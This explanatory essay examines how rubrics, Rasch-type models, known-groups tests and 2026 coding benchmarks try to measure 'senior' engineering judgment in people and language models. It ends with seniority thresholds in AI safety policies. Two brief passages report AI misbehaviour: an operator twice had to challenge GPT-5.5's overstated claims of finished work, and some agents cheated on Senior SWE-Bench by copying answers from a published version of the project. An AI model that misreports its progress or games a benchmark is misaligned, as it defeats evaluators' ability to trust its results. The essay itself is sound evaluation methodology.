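The confusion goes away if each boundary is defined as the ability at which a test taker has a 50% chance of reaching the level above it or a higher one, as *Rasch-Andrich Thresholds and Rasch-Thurstone Thresholds* recommends. These boundaries can't come out in reverse order, because reaching level 2 always includes reaching level 1. For the question with estimates of 1 and −1, they are −0.18 and 0.18, which shows that the middle level is narrow. They also correspond to the two shares that an evaluator would report.

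### Correcting for strict graders

Some graders are stricter than others, as the human grading studies showed, so a model's score can depend on who graded it. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, added a term for this. In the version for three-level grades, the many-facet Rasch model, a grader j has a severity λⱼ:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δₖ − λⱼ.

Severity works like extra difficulty. On the earlier question with boundaries at −1 and 1.5, a grader with a severity of 0.5 would give level 2 to an answer from a model with an ability of 0 about 8% of the time. A more lenient grader, with a severity of −0.5, would do so about 23% of the time. Once a computer has estimated the severities, it can calculate what the model would have scored with an average grader.

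Scores can be adjusted for each grader's severity only if the graders' work overlaps. If one engineer grades all of model A's answers and another grades all of model B's, a difference in scores could come from the models or the graders, and no formula can separate the two. Having both engineers grade some of each model's answers makes it possible to tell them apart. Language models used as graders can also be harsh or lenient.

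The formula also assumes that a grader is equally strict at both boundaries. An engineer who gives level 2 only to answers that name the saturated resource may be about as strict as other graders at the lower boundary. A single severity would then make this engineer's level 2 grades too low and correct the level 1 grades too much. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings*, presented at a conference in April 2026, proposes a version with a separate severity for each grader at each boundary. In a simulation and in real data, such differences affected both the distribution of scores and who passed.

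Even that version can't correct for a grader who is strict about one issue, like the Thai bar examiner who gave very low scores for one omission. A severity estimate would treat that grader as strict about everything.

### Is expertise a quantity?

All these models are based on the assumption that engineering judgement is a quantity. In *Measurement in Psychology* (1999), the psychologist Joel Michell argues that researchers have to show that an attribute is a quantity before they can claim to measure it. Length is a quantity because lengths add up. Two one-metre rods laid end to end are as long as one two-metre rod. Nobody has shown that engineering judgement has a comparable structure. A formula based on this assumption can fit the grades even if the assumption is false, so a good fit doesn't prove it.

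In the retry rubric, accepting a fix, making it safer and deciding whether it suits the cause may be different ways of thinking rather than different amounts of one ability. Grades could still fit the partial credit model well if every language model belonged to one of three types, with occasional lapses.

Even if expertise is a quantity, a good fit doesn't fix the spacing. Suppose a second researcher replaces each ability θ with a = e^θ and each difficulty δₖ with dₖ = e^δₖ. The formula becomes

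Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁ = a / dₖ,

and it predicts exactly the same grades. Abilities of 0, 1 and 2 are evenly spaced on the first scale, but on the second they are 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The grades can't show which researcher has the right distances. This is why the claim in *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity* that such measures are linear and objective goes too far.

Supporters of Rasch models reply that data can contradict the models. For instance, the gap in difficulty between two boundaries has to be the same for weak and strong test takers. An attribute with only an order wouldn't need to meet this condition, so meeting it is some evidence of more structure. But the three types of language model might meet it too, so the reply doesn't rule them out.

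A more modest defence is that an evaluator can use the formula without claiming that expertise is a quantity. The formula can predict how often a model will reach level 2 on harder questions or with a stricter grader, and the evaluator can check the prediction against the results. Both researchers would make the same predictions. The evaluator should avoid claiming that one model has improved twice as much as another, since that depends on the scale the researchers chose.

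### A common scale for questions

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) rates what each question demands instead of how good each answer is. The paper provides 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and recognising which information is relevant. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more.

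A model's ability on one of these scales is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success, as long as the other demands are lower. In an example from the 2025 preprint, Llama 3.1 405B correctly answered 62% of the questions where natural science was the dominant demand, and its ability was 4.3. Repeating the level 5 questions 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. The estimate also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, whereas in the partial credit model, adding new language models can change the estimated difficulty of every question.

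Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wanted ratio scales, on which a level 6 question would demand twice as much as a level 3 one. They spaced the levels using the rule of thumb that each step up should make a correct answer about ten times rarer among people. They took the idea from education statistics, which they used to match knowledge levels to stages from elementary school to graduate study. They then applied the same spacing to the other scales.

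This answers part of Michell's objection, because the steps have a stated meaning that others can dispute. But the spacing between levels is defined rather than measured. On this scale a level 4 question is twice as demanding as a level 2 question. If rarity itself were the measure, it would be a hundred times as demanding, and the same data would support both scales. Rarity also depends on what people have learned. If every programming course taught how retries can overload a service, the retry question would drop to a lower level, even though answering it would take the same reasoning.

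In practice, the ratings come from reading the rubrics, not from testing 100,000 people on each question. To check the ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 900 items, with three people per item. Their agreement with one another averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good, and GPT-4o's agreement with their final consensus averaged 0.86. This suggests that people and GPT-4o apply the levels in much the same way, but it doesn't show that the steps between levels are equal.

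The best evidence for the scales is that they help predict results. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues used the demand ratings to predict whether a model would answer a new question correctly. On new tasks and benchmarks, their predictions were better than those of methods based on the text of the questions. Accurate predictions may matter more than whether the demands are true quantities to someone deciding whether to trust a model with a task. But they don't prove that the steps between levels are equal, because a prediction rule can work well using only the order of the levels, for example by checking whether each demand is above a cut-off.

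The method would also need changes to handle the retry question. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues left out tasks with more than one valid answer and required each question to have an objectively correct one. An evaluator could treat each boundary between levels as a separate pass or fail. A model would then have one ability for giving at least junior answers and another for giving senior ones, which would preserve the difference between models A and B. Each question would also need two sets of demand ratings, since remembering a payment ID is much less demanding than realising what "at peak" implies.

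## Whether real junior and senior engineers score differently

A language model can score well on any of these scales without answering as a senior engineer would. The labels "junior" and "senior" imply that senior engineers would score higher than junior ones, and an evaluator can check this with a known-groups test. Junior and senior engineers answer the same questions, graders who can't see names or job titles apply the rubric, and the evaluator compares the two groups' grades.

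Suppose 40 junior and 40 senior engineers answer the retry question. These results are invented:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 10 | 24 | 6 |
| Seniors | 6 | 16 | 18 |

At the upper boundary, 45% of the seniors reach level 2, compared with 15% of the juniors. That gap is about three standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. At the lower boundary, 85% of the seniors and 75% of the juniors reach level 1, a gap of about one standard error. This small gap doesn't count against the rubric, because the lower boundary should separate competent engineers from people who aren't competent yet, and everyone here has an engineering job. Testing the lower boundary requires a third group, such as students.

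The two groups' grades also overlap a lot. More than half of the seniors gave an answer graded below senior. In random pairs of one junior and one senior, ignoring ties, the senior has the higher grade 74% of the time. This share is called the hit rate, and guessing would give 50%.

The hit rate is more useful than a difference in averages because a large enough sample can make almost any difference statistically significant. With 400 people per group, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations is nearly three standard errors, yet a random senior would outscore a random junior only about 56% of the time.

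Testing only the least and most experienced engineers makes the overlap between junior and senior scores look smaller than it is. McAbee (2018) warns that comparing experts with novices can inflate effects, because the people in the study vary more than the population of interest. An evaluator who recruits only new graduates and engineers with twenty years' experience will find a large gap but learn little about the people in between, so the study should include mid-level engineers too.

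### What would count against the rubric

The evaluator should decide which results would count as failure before anyone grades the answers. The scale would fail most clearly if seniors reached level 2 no more often than juniors in a sample large enough to show a useful gap. It would also be bad if the gap vanished among answers of similar length, since that would suggest that seniors score higher because they write more. If most juniors reach level 2, the boundary may still separate good advice from limited advice, but "senior" is the wrong name for level 2.

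Finding that senior engineers score higher than juniors is weaker evidence for the rubric than finding no difference is against it. Seniors are also older, know more technical terms and have had more practice at explaining decisions to colleagues. Even a rubric that gave a point for every technical term might score them higher.

### How many people and questions

The sample size depends on the number of people more than the number of answers, because ten answers from one engineer reflect the same habits. A common approximation for the number of engineers needed in each group is

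n ≈ 16 / (d² × r_k).

Here d is the true gap between the groups in standard deviations, and r_k is the reliability of an engineer's average over k questions. The 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. The Spearman–Brown formula, used earlier for several graders, also works for several questions. If a single question has a reliability of 0.15 and the true gap is one standard deviation, the requirements are roughly:

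| Questions per engineer | Engineers per group | Answers to grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 | 214 |
| 10 | 25 | 500 |
| 20 | 21 | 840 |

Testing engineers on one question would require the fewest answers, but the result would apply only to that question. In medical exams, results have differed between tasks. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) covers exams in which candidates go through a series of practical stations. According to Wood and Pugh, the conclusion in its title became a doctrine, although it rested mainly on two psychiatry stations. Wood and Pugh looked at 27 stations taken by doctors in their first to fourth years of specialist training. On 13 stations, checklist scores and overall ratings rose equally with training. Only one station showed the pattern behind the doctrine, in which ratings rose but checklist scores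 did not.

*Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians doing heart ultrasounds, likewise found that both a checklist and an overall rating distinguished levels of expertise. The checklist used a five-point scale instead of yes or no, which may have helped it do this.

Ten questions and 25 engineers per group are enough to detect a gap of this size but not to measure the overlap well. A hit rate of 71% in such a study could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%. With 100 engineers per group, the range would be about 64% to 79%.

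### Job titles and measured skill

*Construction and Validation of an Instrument for Measuring Programming Skill* (Bergersen, Sjøberg and Dybå, 2014) describes a test in which 65 professional developers from eight countries spent two days on 19 Java programming tasks. The researchers used a Rasch model for graded scores, like the partial credit model, to turn the results into a measure of skill. This measure correlated with outside variables as theory predicted.

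Bergersen and colleagues explain that the scores in this test are cumulative, so work that scores 2 on a task also meets the requirements for 0 and 1. The retry rubric breaks this rule because the terse answer gets level 2 without a safeguard against double charges. If many seniors answer that way, the evaluator should report how often level 2 answers lack the safeguard, because a reader could reasonably assume that a senior answer includes everything a junior one does.

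Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl (2019) compared job titles with test results in *Relations between effort estimates, skill indicators, and measured programming skill*. They had 104 Java developers from a Polish and a Ukrainian company complete five tasks. The companies had already classified the developers as junior, intermediate or senior, and an engineer without access to those classifications produced the skill scores.

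The titles had a hit rate of 57%, and their rank correlation with skill was 0.14. The least skilled quarter of the sample included 26% of the seniors and 29% of the juniors. The groups differed more in the most skilled quarter, which included 29% of the seniors and 7% of the juniors.

If a new rubric had a hit rate of 57%, we couldn't tell whether the rubric or the job titles were at fault. Jørgensen and colleagues could be fairly confident that the titles were at fault because earlier work had validated their test. Even so, five tasks give a noisy measure, which weakens every correlation with it. The tasks also tested whether people could write working code, typically in under 40 minutes. Seniors may have a larger advantage in deciding whether a change is a good idea, which is what the retry question tests.

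Years of experience were a slightly better predictor than titles, with a hit rate of 60% and a rank correlation of 0.28. *Empirical Evaluation of the Effects of Experience on Code Quality* analysed ten experiments with 115 programmers at four companies and three universities, and found that programming experience in industry had no apparent effect on code quality or productivity. Programming experience at university and familiarity with the tools tended to help. Dieste, Aranda and colleagues suggest that routine work doesn't improve performance the way deliberate practice does. For example, an engineer who has added retries to services for ten years but has never seen a service overloaded may have learned nothing about overload.

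### Why titles are a poor standard

Employers mean different things by the same title. In the study by Jørgensen and colleagues, the median junior at one company had a skill score of −0.02. At the other company, the median intermediate scored −0.30 and the median senior 0.12. The first company's typical junior therefore scored above the second's typical intermediate and close to its typical senior. Seniors had 2 to 27 years of experience, and one junior had worked professionally for 8.6 years.

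The companies used the categories to set hourly rates, and Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may have meant them to describe experience or the ability to work without support. Engineers can also be promoted for running larger projects or dealing well with clients. These may be good reasons to promote an engineer, even one who would approve the colleague's three retries.

A known-groups test that relies on job titles should compare juniors and seniors within each company. If most of the juniors came from one company and most of the seniors from another, a difference between the companies could be mistaken for a difference in seniority, or could hide one.

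### Where juniors fall behind

Job titles carry some information, particularly about difficult work. The table gives the share of developers in Jørgensen and colleagues' study who completed each task correctly.

| Task | Junior | Intermediate | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend a coffee machine program | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Write tests for a program that lists files | 76% | 83% | 70% |
| Extend a cash machine program | 70% | 63% | 67% |
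| Modify a laser controller | 22% | 53% | 47% |
| Fix and extend a medical ordering system | 4% | 19% | 20% |

Juniors fell clearly behind only on the two hardest tasks, and seniors never clearly outscored intermediates. The figures are rough, since they come from about 28 juniors and 31 seniors, but they suggest that a question most juniors can answer well won't help much in judging seniority, however good its rubric is.

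An earlier experiment found that how skilled an engineer looks can depend on the material. Arisholm and Sjøberg (2004), in *Evaluating the Effect of a Delegated versus Centralized Control Style*, hired 99 junior, intermediate and senior consultants for a day to change a Java program. Half worked on a centralised design, in which a few parts of the program control the rest, and half on a delegated design, which spreads control over many cooperating parts and which experts tend to prefer. Seniors were faster with the delegated design, but juniors had serious trouble understanding it and did far better with the centralised one.

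In a 2008 lecture on these experiments, *Experiments on Object-Oriented Analysis and Design*, Arisholm suggests that novices trace code step by step, which is harder when control is spread out. Random assignment within each group balanced the consultants' levels and companies across the two designs, so the result is unlikely to come from one company's seniors all getting the easier version.

In *Evaluating Pair Programming with Respect to System Complexity and Programmer Expertise*, Arisholm, Gallis and colleagues (2007) added 98 pairs of consultants, bringing the total to 295 people. According to Arisholm's lecture, working in pairs raised the share of correct solutions by 73% among juniors and 4% among intermediates, and lowered it by 8% among seniors. The juniors gained mainly on the delegated design, where juniors working alone had struggled most. The pairs took part about three years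 after the individuals, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to these results.

An evaluator can use the same idea to make the known-groups test more demanding. A randomly chosen half of the engineers get the usual retry question, and the other half get the version that gives away the diagnosis by beginning "The database is saturated at peak." If the upper boundary depends on diagnosing the problem, the seniors' lead should be smaller on the second version. If the lead stays the same, seniors are probably scoring higher for some other reason, such as knowing more about retry limits. The evaluator should check that neither version is so easy that nearly everyone gets level 2, because that alone would shrink the gap.

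### Alternatives to job titles

An alternative is to ask engineers which colleagues they trust to judge a risky change. Stack Overflow's *Measurable and meaningful skill levels for developers* (2022) argues that the best indicator of a developer's skill is the judgement of other skilled engineers. It proposes a five-level matrix from beginner to expert, which developers, their peers or their managers can fill in. The claim about peer judgement is an opinion rather than a finding. Peer nomination does have an advantage over job titles, because engineers can be asked specifically about judgement. But it favours people whose work is visible or who are pleasant to ask, and it can only rank engineers who work with the same colleagues.

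Self-assessment takes even less effort. In the study by Jørgensen and colleagues, developers' ratings of their own programming skill had a hit rate of 65%, better than the job titles their employers gave them. But when the developers estimated four larger projects that they did not carry out, the least skilled quarter gave the lowest estimates, averaging 43 hours compared with 66 for the most skilled quarter. Confidence about a large piece of work could therefore be a sign of low skill.

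Measured performance is the strongest alternative. For the retry question, engineers could operate a simulated payment service that starts timing out at peak, and the evaluator could record whether their changes restored payments or made the overload worse. If the rubric works, engineers who gave level 2 answers should do better in the simulation. They should answer the written question first, since the simulation would teach them the answer. The simulation would take hours per person and cover only one kind of problem, so it suits a small sample used to check a larger study.

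A panel can also define the standard without testing anyone. In the Angoff method, experts imagine a candidate who barely deserves to pass and estimate that person's chance of success on each question. Suppose five engineers imagine someone who is barely senior and estimate the chance of a level 2 answer to the retry question at 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, for an average of 0.54. If the averages for 20 questions add up to 10.8, the panel's standard for "senior" is about 11 level 2 answers out of 20.

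The method sets a pass mark, which a rubric doesn't provide, and allows for occasional poor answers from seniors. It can't show that the rubric measures expertise, because the panel takes the questions and levels as given. Experts may also forget how hard a problem is for other people, but known-groups results can correct for this. If the panel had put a senior's chance of reaching level 2 at 0.9 when only 45% of actual seniors reached it, the panel's standard would describe an idealised engineer.

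### When seniors write their own test

A rubric can pass a known-groups test simply because seniors wrote it from their own answers. Suppose their company's worst outage came from the card network's limit on requests, so they require a level 2 answer to mention limits outside the company. Their senior colleagues would do well because they remember the outage, and new juniors would not, so the test would measure who was at the company when it happened.

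*The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for banking, consulting, law and medicine. Its 76 experts wrote the 200 tasks and their rubrics, and other experts reviewed each task. Expert annotators also graded answers to check the model graders. Relying on experts for this work is sensible, but it doesn't show how experts would score on the tasks themselves. GPT-5's top score of 64.2% can't be compared with an assumed 100% for human experts, because a banker from another firm would probably miss some of the roughly 20 criteria in a typical banking rubric.

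The best model solved 24% of the tasks in *Senior SWE-Bench*, a benchmark that assesses coding agents as senior engineers. A reader of matt_d's forum thread on the benchmark asked what a competent human would score. GDPval comes closer to answering this for its own tasks, because it compared models' work with professionals'. But it didn't compare junior and senior professionals, so it can't show whether its grading separates them.

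Another reader in the thread pointed out that the human could use the model too. That would undermine a known-groups test, since a junior and a senior who both paste in the retry question may hand in nearly the same answer. The engineers should work under supervision without a language model, with the same time limit and the same instructions about who the answer is for.

Using different people for each role removes much of the circularity. The people who write the rubric finish it before they see any test answers. The test takers come from several other companies, each of which supplies both juniors and seniors, and none of their answers helped to define the levels. The graders come from neither group. They get the answers in random order, without job titles or remarks such as "in my fifteen years of doing this", and guess each test taker's seniority after grading. If they often guess correctly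 even among answers with the same grade, something in the writing reveals seniority and may have influenced the grades too.

In the outage example, seniors from other companies would often miss the requirement about outside limits, which would reveal the mistake. But separating the roles can't reveal a mistaken belief that senior engineers everywhere share. If the whole profession overrated some practice, authors would reward it, seniors would recommend it and graders would approve it, even if the three groups were independent of one another.

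The rubric needs support that doesn't depend on what senior engineers say. The upper boundary of the retry question has such support, because simple arithmetic shows that retries don't help a saturated service. A simulation could test the same claim under more realistic conditions. A rule that a senior answer must propose a dashboard would have no such support, even if every senior engineer in the study proposed one.

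## What a "senior" score says about a model

A known-groups test can show that a rubric distinguishes senior engineers from junior ones. Calling a language model "senior" because it earned that grade also means assuming that the grade means the same thing for a model as for a person. Two coding benchmarks from 2026 have "senior" in their names, and AI companies use similar words in their policies on when a model needs extra safeguards.

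### One rewrite, scored out of 100

In Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), coding agents, which are language models that can read, edit and run code, rewrite part of a real product called Proof, a document editor that several people can use at once. Proof kept crashing because several parts of the system could each change what counted as the current document. A good rewrite gives one part control of the document's contents, sends every change through it and deletes the competing code. The rubric has six criteria, two of which are worth 25 points each: making the system simpler and providing evidence that it still works correctly. An agent's own passing tests count only as supporting evidence.

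In results as of June 2026, two senior engineers who rewrote the same code scored 89 and 96. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63, GPT-5.5 scored 62.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5. Including human scores on the same task is a strength, since most benchmarks have none.

But Every used the two human rewrites to calibrate the rubric, which partly explains their high scores. Every treats the mid-90s as the senior baseline for this task and a score in the high 80s as a credible design with gaps. One of the two senior engineers scored below that baseline, so it is based only on the other's score. Every reports no scores for junior engineers, so we can't tell whether they would have scored 40 or 85.

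The models also had different amounts of help. The opening prompt asks only for a plan, although most of the points are for the finished system, so an operator had to tell each model to continue. The operator told Fable 5 to build the rewrite, run the tests and check the code against every principle in its plan. The operator told Opus 4.8 to remove the old ways of changing a document, which one 17-point criterion rewards. GPT-5.5 carried out a plan by Opus 4.7, and the operator twice had to challenge GPT-5.5's claims about what it had finished. Noticing that work is incomplete and deciding what to do next are part of a senior engineer's job, so the scores partly reflect the operator's judgment.

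GPT-5.5 scored 16.5 out of 20 for its plan and Opus 4.7 scored 12.5, although Opus 4.7 had written the plan that GPT-5.5 used. But Every reconstructed the scores on each criterion afterwards to match the models' totals, so the breakdown is weak evidence about which skills a model has.

Every shows one selected run per model. For Opus 4.7, it also gives the scores of two model graders, 29 and 38. That nine-point gap is larger than the seven-point gap between the two engineers. If Fable 5's 91 were the midpoint of an equally wide gap, one grader would have scored it below both engineers and the other just below the better one. Fable 5's 28-point lead over Opus 4.8 is harder to attribute to the grader, though the different instructions and a higher effort setting may explain some of it. The result shows that a model, with some direction, once produced a rewrite about as good as those of two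 senior engineers, according to a rubric fitted to their work.

### A hundred tasks and a judgment of taste

Snorkel AI, a company that makes training data and benchmarks, built the broader Senior SWE-Bench with researchers at Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In the launch announcement (Snorkel AI, 2026), project lead Henry Ehrenberg argues that most benchmarks "treat agents like junior engineers" by giving them overly specific requirements and mainly checking whether the code is correct.

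The 100 tasks come from real changes to twelve open-source projects, mostly by engineers with at least 100 earlier contributions to the same project. The instructions resemble messages from a colleague. In one, the colleague reports that a database backlog on live systems grows without limit while everything else seems to work, and asks the agent to find out why. According to Snorkel's site for the benchmark, the median instruction is 31% as long as the median in SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier benchmark.

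Short instructions make grading harder. In a talk that Snorkel published in July 2026, Ehrenberg describes a feature for running a task in several steps. The original engineer had the program look for a folder called "steps", but "phases" would have worked just as well. A test written in advance would fail an agent that chose "phases", unless the instruction specified the name. Snorkel therefore has a second agent read the submitted code and write tests to fit it, following an expert's recipe.

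Ehrenberg considers three kinds of requirement fair to test: behaviour the instruction asks for, conventions in the existing code that affect how it works, and good practice with no defensible alternative, such as not returning 20 million items in a single reply.

A solution that passes the behaviour tests is a "basic" solve. A "tasteful" solve must also satisfy a rubric for the task, stay under a length limit, follow the project's conventions and compare acceptably with the expert's solution. Snorkel judges code against the project's conventions because a general-purpose grader might, for example, demand documentation for every function in a project that deliberately omits it. The bar for quality is low, since any score above 2 out of 5 passes. Ehrenberg compares this to getting better than a D.

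"Senior" therefore describes Snorkel's tasks more than the standard of the answers. The tasks are work that experienced engineers did, and a solution passes if it works and isn't clearly poor. Snorkel reports no score for human engineers attempting the tasks under the same conditions. Their score would probably be below 100%, since the maintainers in METR's (2026) experiment rejected about a third of the human-written changes they reviewed. The tasks do seem solvable, because agents given extra hints solved all but about five.

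Claude Fable 5 led with 29.1% tasteful solves in mid-July 2026. Two weeks later it was tied with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.7%. On Snorkel's leaderboard in late November, Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 39.3% tasteful and 61.8% basic solves, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 36.8% and 60%. The leaderboard did not yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

Fable 5 gained 5.6 points without changing, so more than half of the rise from 29.1% to 39.3% came from changes in measurement. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, explains that each model now attempts every task three times and that two model graders share the judging. Snorkel now excludes 5 tasks because of cheating, down from 12. Some agents that couldn't reach the project's website installed a published copy of the project and took the answer from it. The leaderboard entry for Fable 5 also uses a lower effort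 setting than before. With 95 tasks left, Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by the equivalent of between two and three tasks.

### How stable the verdict is

The programmer Dan Luu tested the launch version, which had one run per task and one grader. Luu reports in *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* that a coding agent regraded the published solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ten times, using the same grader model as Snorkel. The verdict on whether a solution was tasteful differed from the official one 23% of the time. The solutions had not changed, so all of this variation came from the grader.

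Most of the variation between regradings came from the comparison with the expert's solution, which flipped in 32% of regradings. The check on the project's habits flipped in 5% and the task rubric in 3%. These two checks give the grader something more definite to look for, so their steadiness is some support for level descriptions like those in the retry rubric, although a check can also be steady because nearly every solution passes it.

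Luu then replaced the grader with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the number of solutions graded tasteful fell by more than half for both models. Repeating the grading can't show which grader is right. Snorkel averages the scores of two graders, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Ehrenberg reports that this made repeated gradings more consistent and lowered scores by about 4%, while agreement with human experts stayed similar. Averaging is a reasonable response to the 23%, but it can't determine how strict the standard should be.

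Luu's other main objection is to the length limit, which fails any solution at least twice as long as the expert's. On one task, the expert changed 61 lines and GLM-5.2 changed 121. GLM-5.2 passed, but would have failed with one more line. On another task, the expert replaced a single line. Claude Opus 4.7 made what looks like the same fix, but failed because it spread the fix over several lines for readability.

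Luu suggests replacing the limit with a continuous score such as 2R/(R + N), where R is the length of the expert's solution and N is the length of the agent's. A solution of equal length gets 1, and a longer one gets less. For GLM-5.2, the extra line would lower the score from 0.670 to 0.667 instead of turning a pass into a fail. Luu accepts that any such formula is also arbitrary, but argues that a formula makes the arbitrariness easier to see.

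The objection applies to every scale with levels, including the one for the retry question, where a single sentence can separate level 1 from level 2. A boundary is easier to defend when crossing it changes what someone should do with the answer. Recognising that the service may be saturated changes the advice, but a 122nd line of code rarely changes whether a team should accept a fix. When a boundary matters, an evaluator can still report how many answers changed level when graded again.

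### Skills that come together in people

When a senior engineer answers the retry question well, colleagues assume that the engineer can also read a log file and knows not to delete the payments database or charge customers twice. This assumption is usually safe because people tend to learn these things in a certain order. Someone who has dealt with several overloaded services has generally spent years on simpler work first, and colleagues would have noticed repeated mistakes.

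A language model learns from text that mixes elementary and advanced material, so there is less reason to expect it to learn them in that order. For example, the earlier answer with senior framing and a new payment ID contains an error that the ordinary junior answer avoids.

Suppose that 60 of 100 engineers identify the overload, and a model identifies it in 60 of 100 answers to similar questions. One of those 60 engineers also recommends a harmful step, as the model does in nine of its 60 answers. A rubric that checks only the diagnosis places 60% of each group's answers at level 2. That is nearly right for the engineers, because 59 of those answers are safe to follow, but only 51 of the model's are. Someone who tested the rubric only on engineers would see the mistake once in 100 answers and might decide that it didn't need a gate. Trials should therefore include answers from models, and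 a gate can be worth having even if hardly any engineer would fail it.

The two solve rates on Snorkel's November leaderboard show how differently models can combine skills:

| Model | Basic solves | Tasteful solves | Share of basic solves that were tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4% | 27.7% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
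| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 36.8% | 27.4% | 74% |

Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Terra have almost the same tasteful rate, but Gemini's code worked about 20 points more often. That gap is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The tasteful rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how often either model's code works. No engineers took the test, so the table can't show whether they would differ less.

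*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) introduces TASTE-BENCH, whose questions present a task, the work so far and two candidates for what comes next, one of which the evidence supports. The paper compares eleven models' results with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug fixes checked by automated tests. GPT-5.5 ranked eighth on the bug fixes and second on taste. DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked fifth on the bug fixes and tenth on taste. Only 2 of its 1,004 responses were unreadable, so formatting errors don't explain the drop.

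Despite these reversals, eleven models are too few to establish how closely the two skills are related. The 95% interval for the correlation is 0.04 to 0.89, or −0.30 to 0.79 for the engineering questions alone. The skills could be almost unrelated in models, or about as closely related as we would expect in people. The bug-fix scores also came from a public leaderboard that did not always use the same effort settings.

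Every noticed a related pattern in its rewrites. Models often named the right principle early on, then lost points for dropping fixes that the team had made after earlier crashes. A correct diagnosis was weaker evidence of careful work to follow in these models than it might be in an engineer, so a written answer that earns level 2 may be weaker evidence of how well a model would carry out its own advice.

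### Differential item functioning

Educational measurement has a way to check whether a question works the same way for two groups. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people with the same ability but from different groups have different chances of doing well on it. For the upper boundary of the retry question, there is DIF between engineers and models if

P(level 2 | ability θ, engineer) ≠ P(level 2 | ability θ, model)

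at some level of ability. A difference in the groups' average grades is not enough, because one group may simply be better overall. Researchers therefore compare people with similar scores on the other questions. Here are invented results for 80 engineers and 80 models that each answered 20 questions:

| Level 2 answers on the other 19 questions | Engineers at level 2 on the retry question | Models at level 2 on the retry question |
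|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 12 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 10 to 19 | 24 of 40 | 32 of 40 |

In the lower band, the models' odds of reaching level 2 are 20 to 20, or 1, and the engineers' are 12 to 28, or 0.43. The models' odds are therefore 2.3 times as high in this band, and they are 2.7 times as high in the upper band. The Mantel–Haenszel method, a standard test for differential item functioning (DIF), combines the bands into a single ratio of about 2.5. If the question worked the same way for both groups, the ratio would be close to 1.

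The real retry question might favour models because Google and AWS have both published warnings about retrying under overload. That advice probably appears many times in a model's training data, while an engineer may have to work it out or learn it during an outage. A level 2 answer would then be weaker evidence of judgment in a model than in an engineer. A question about an unpublished failure in one company's own systems would be a fairer test of both.

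A DIF test comparing people with models can find questions that favour one group more than the other questions do, but it can't detect an advantage that runs through the whole test. If all 20 questions were short, self-contained and answerable in text, all of them might favour models over engineers who normally work with dashboards and colleagues. Matching people and models on their scores for the other 19 questions would hide this advantage, because it would affect those scores too. Evaluators also rarely have 80 models to compare, and models from one developer may share so many habits that they amount to a smaller sample.

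Neither "senior" benchmark has the human results that such a test needs, since Every has them for two engineers on one task and Snorkel has none. Both do allow comparisons between models. The three models that tied at 34.7% each tastefully solved 33 tasks, but all three succeeded on only 13 of the same tasks. Exactly two models solved another 18, and just one solved another 24. All three would have solved only about 4 of the same tasks if their successes had been unrelated, and the same 33 if task difficulty had been the same for every model and the results had no noise.

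Models with the same score don't necessarily have the same abilities. Some of the differences in their results would also appear between two runs of a single model, and some come from the graders, but there are also signs of systematic differences. In the July talk, Ehrenberg said that Claude models did best on tasks in the programming languages Elixir and Go, while GPT-5.6 Sol led on tasks that combined Python and TypeScript. On another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 scored 67% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54% over four attempts at each task. Luu counted 57 tasks on which GPT-5.5 did better, 22 on which Opus 4.8 did better, and 34 ties. A team whose work resembled those 22 tasks would be better off with Opus 4.8, despite its lower overall score.

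### Seniority in safety policies

AI companies also use job levels to describe dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets High and Critical thresholds in several areas. OpenAI commits to sufficiently reducing the risks of a model that reaches High before deploying it, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development.

One area that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers is AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the policy, quotes the High threshold for this area. A model reaches it if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. The commentary considers this threshold low enough, on the grounds that the self-improvement abilities of models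 below it aren't frightening.

Anthropic used a more junior label in the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A model crossed one of the policy's AI research thresholds if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

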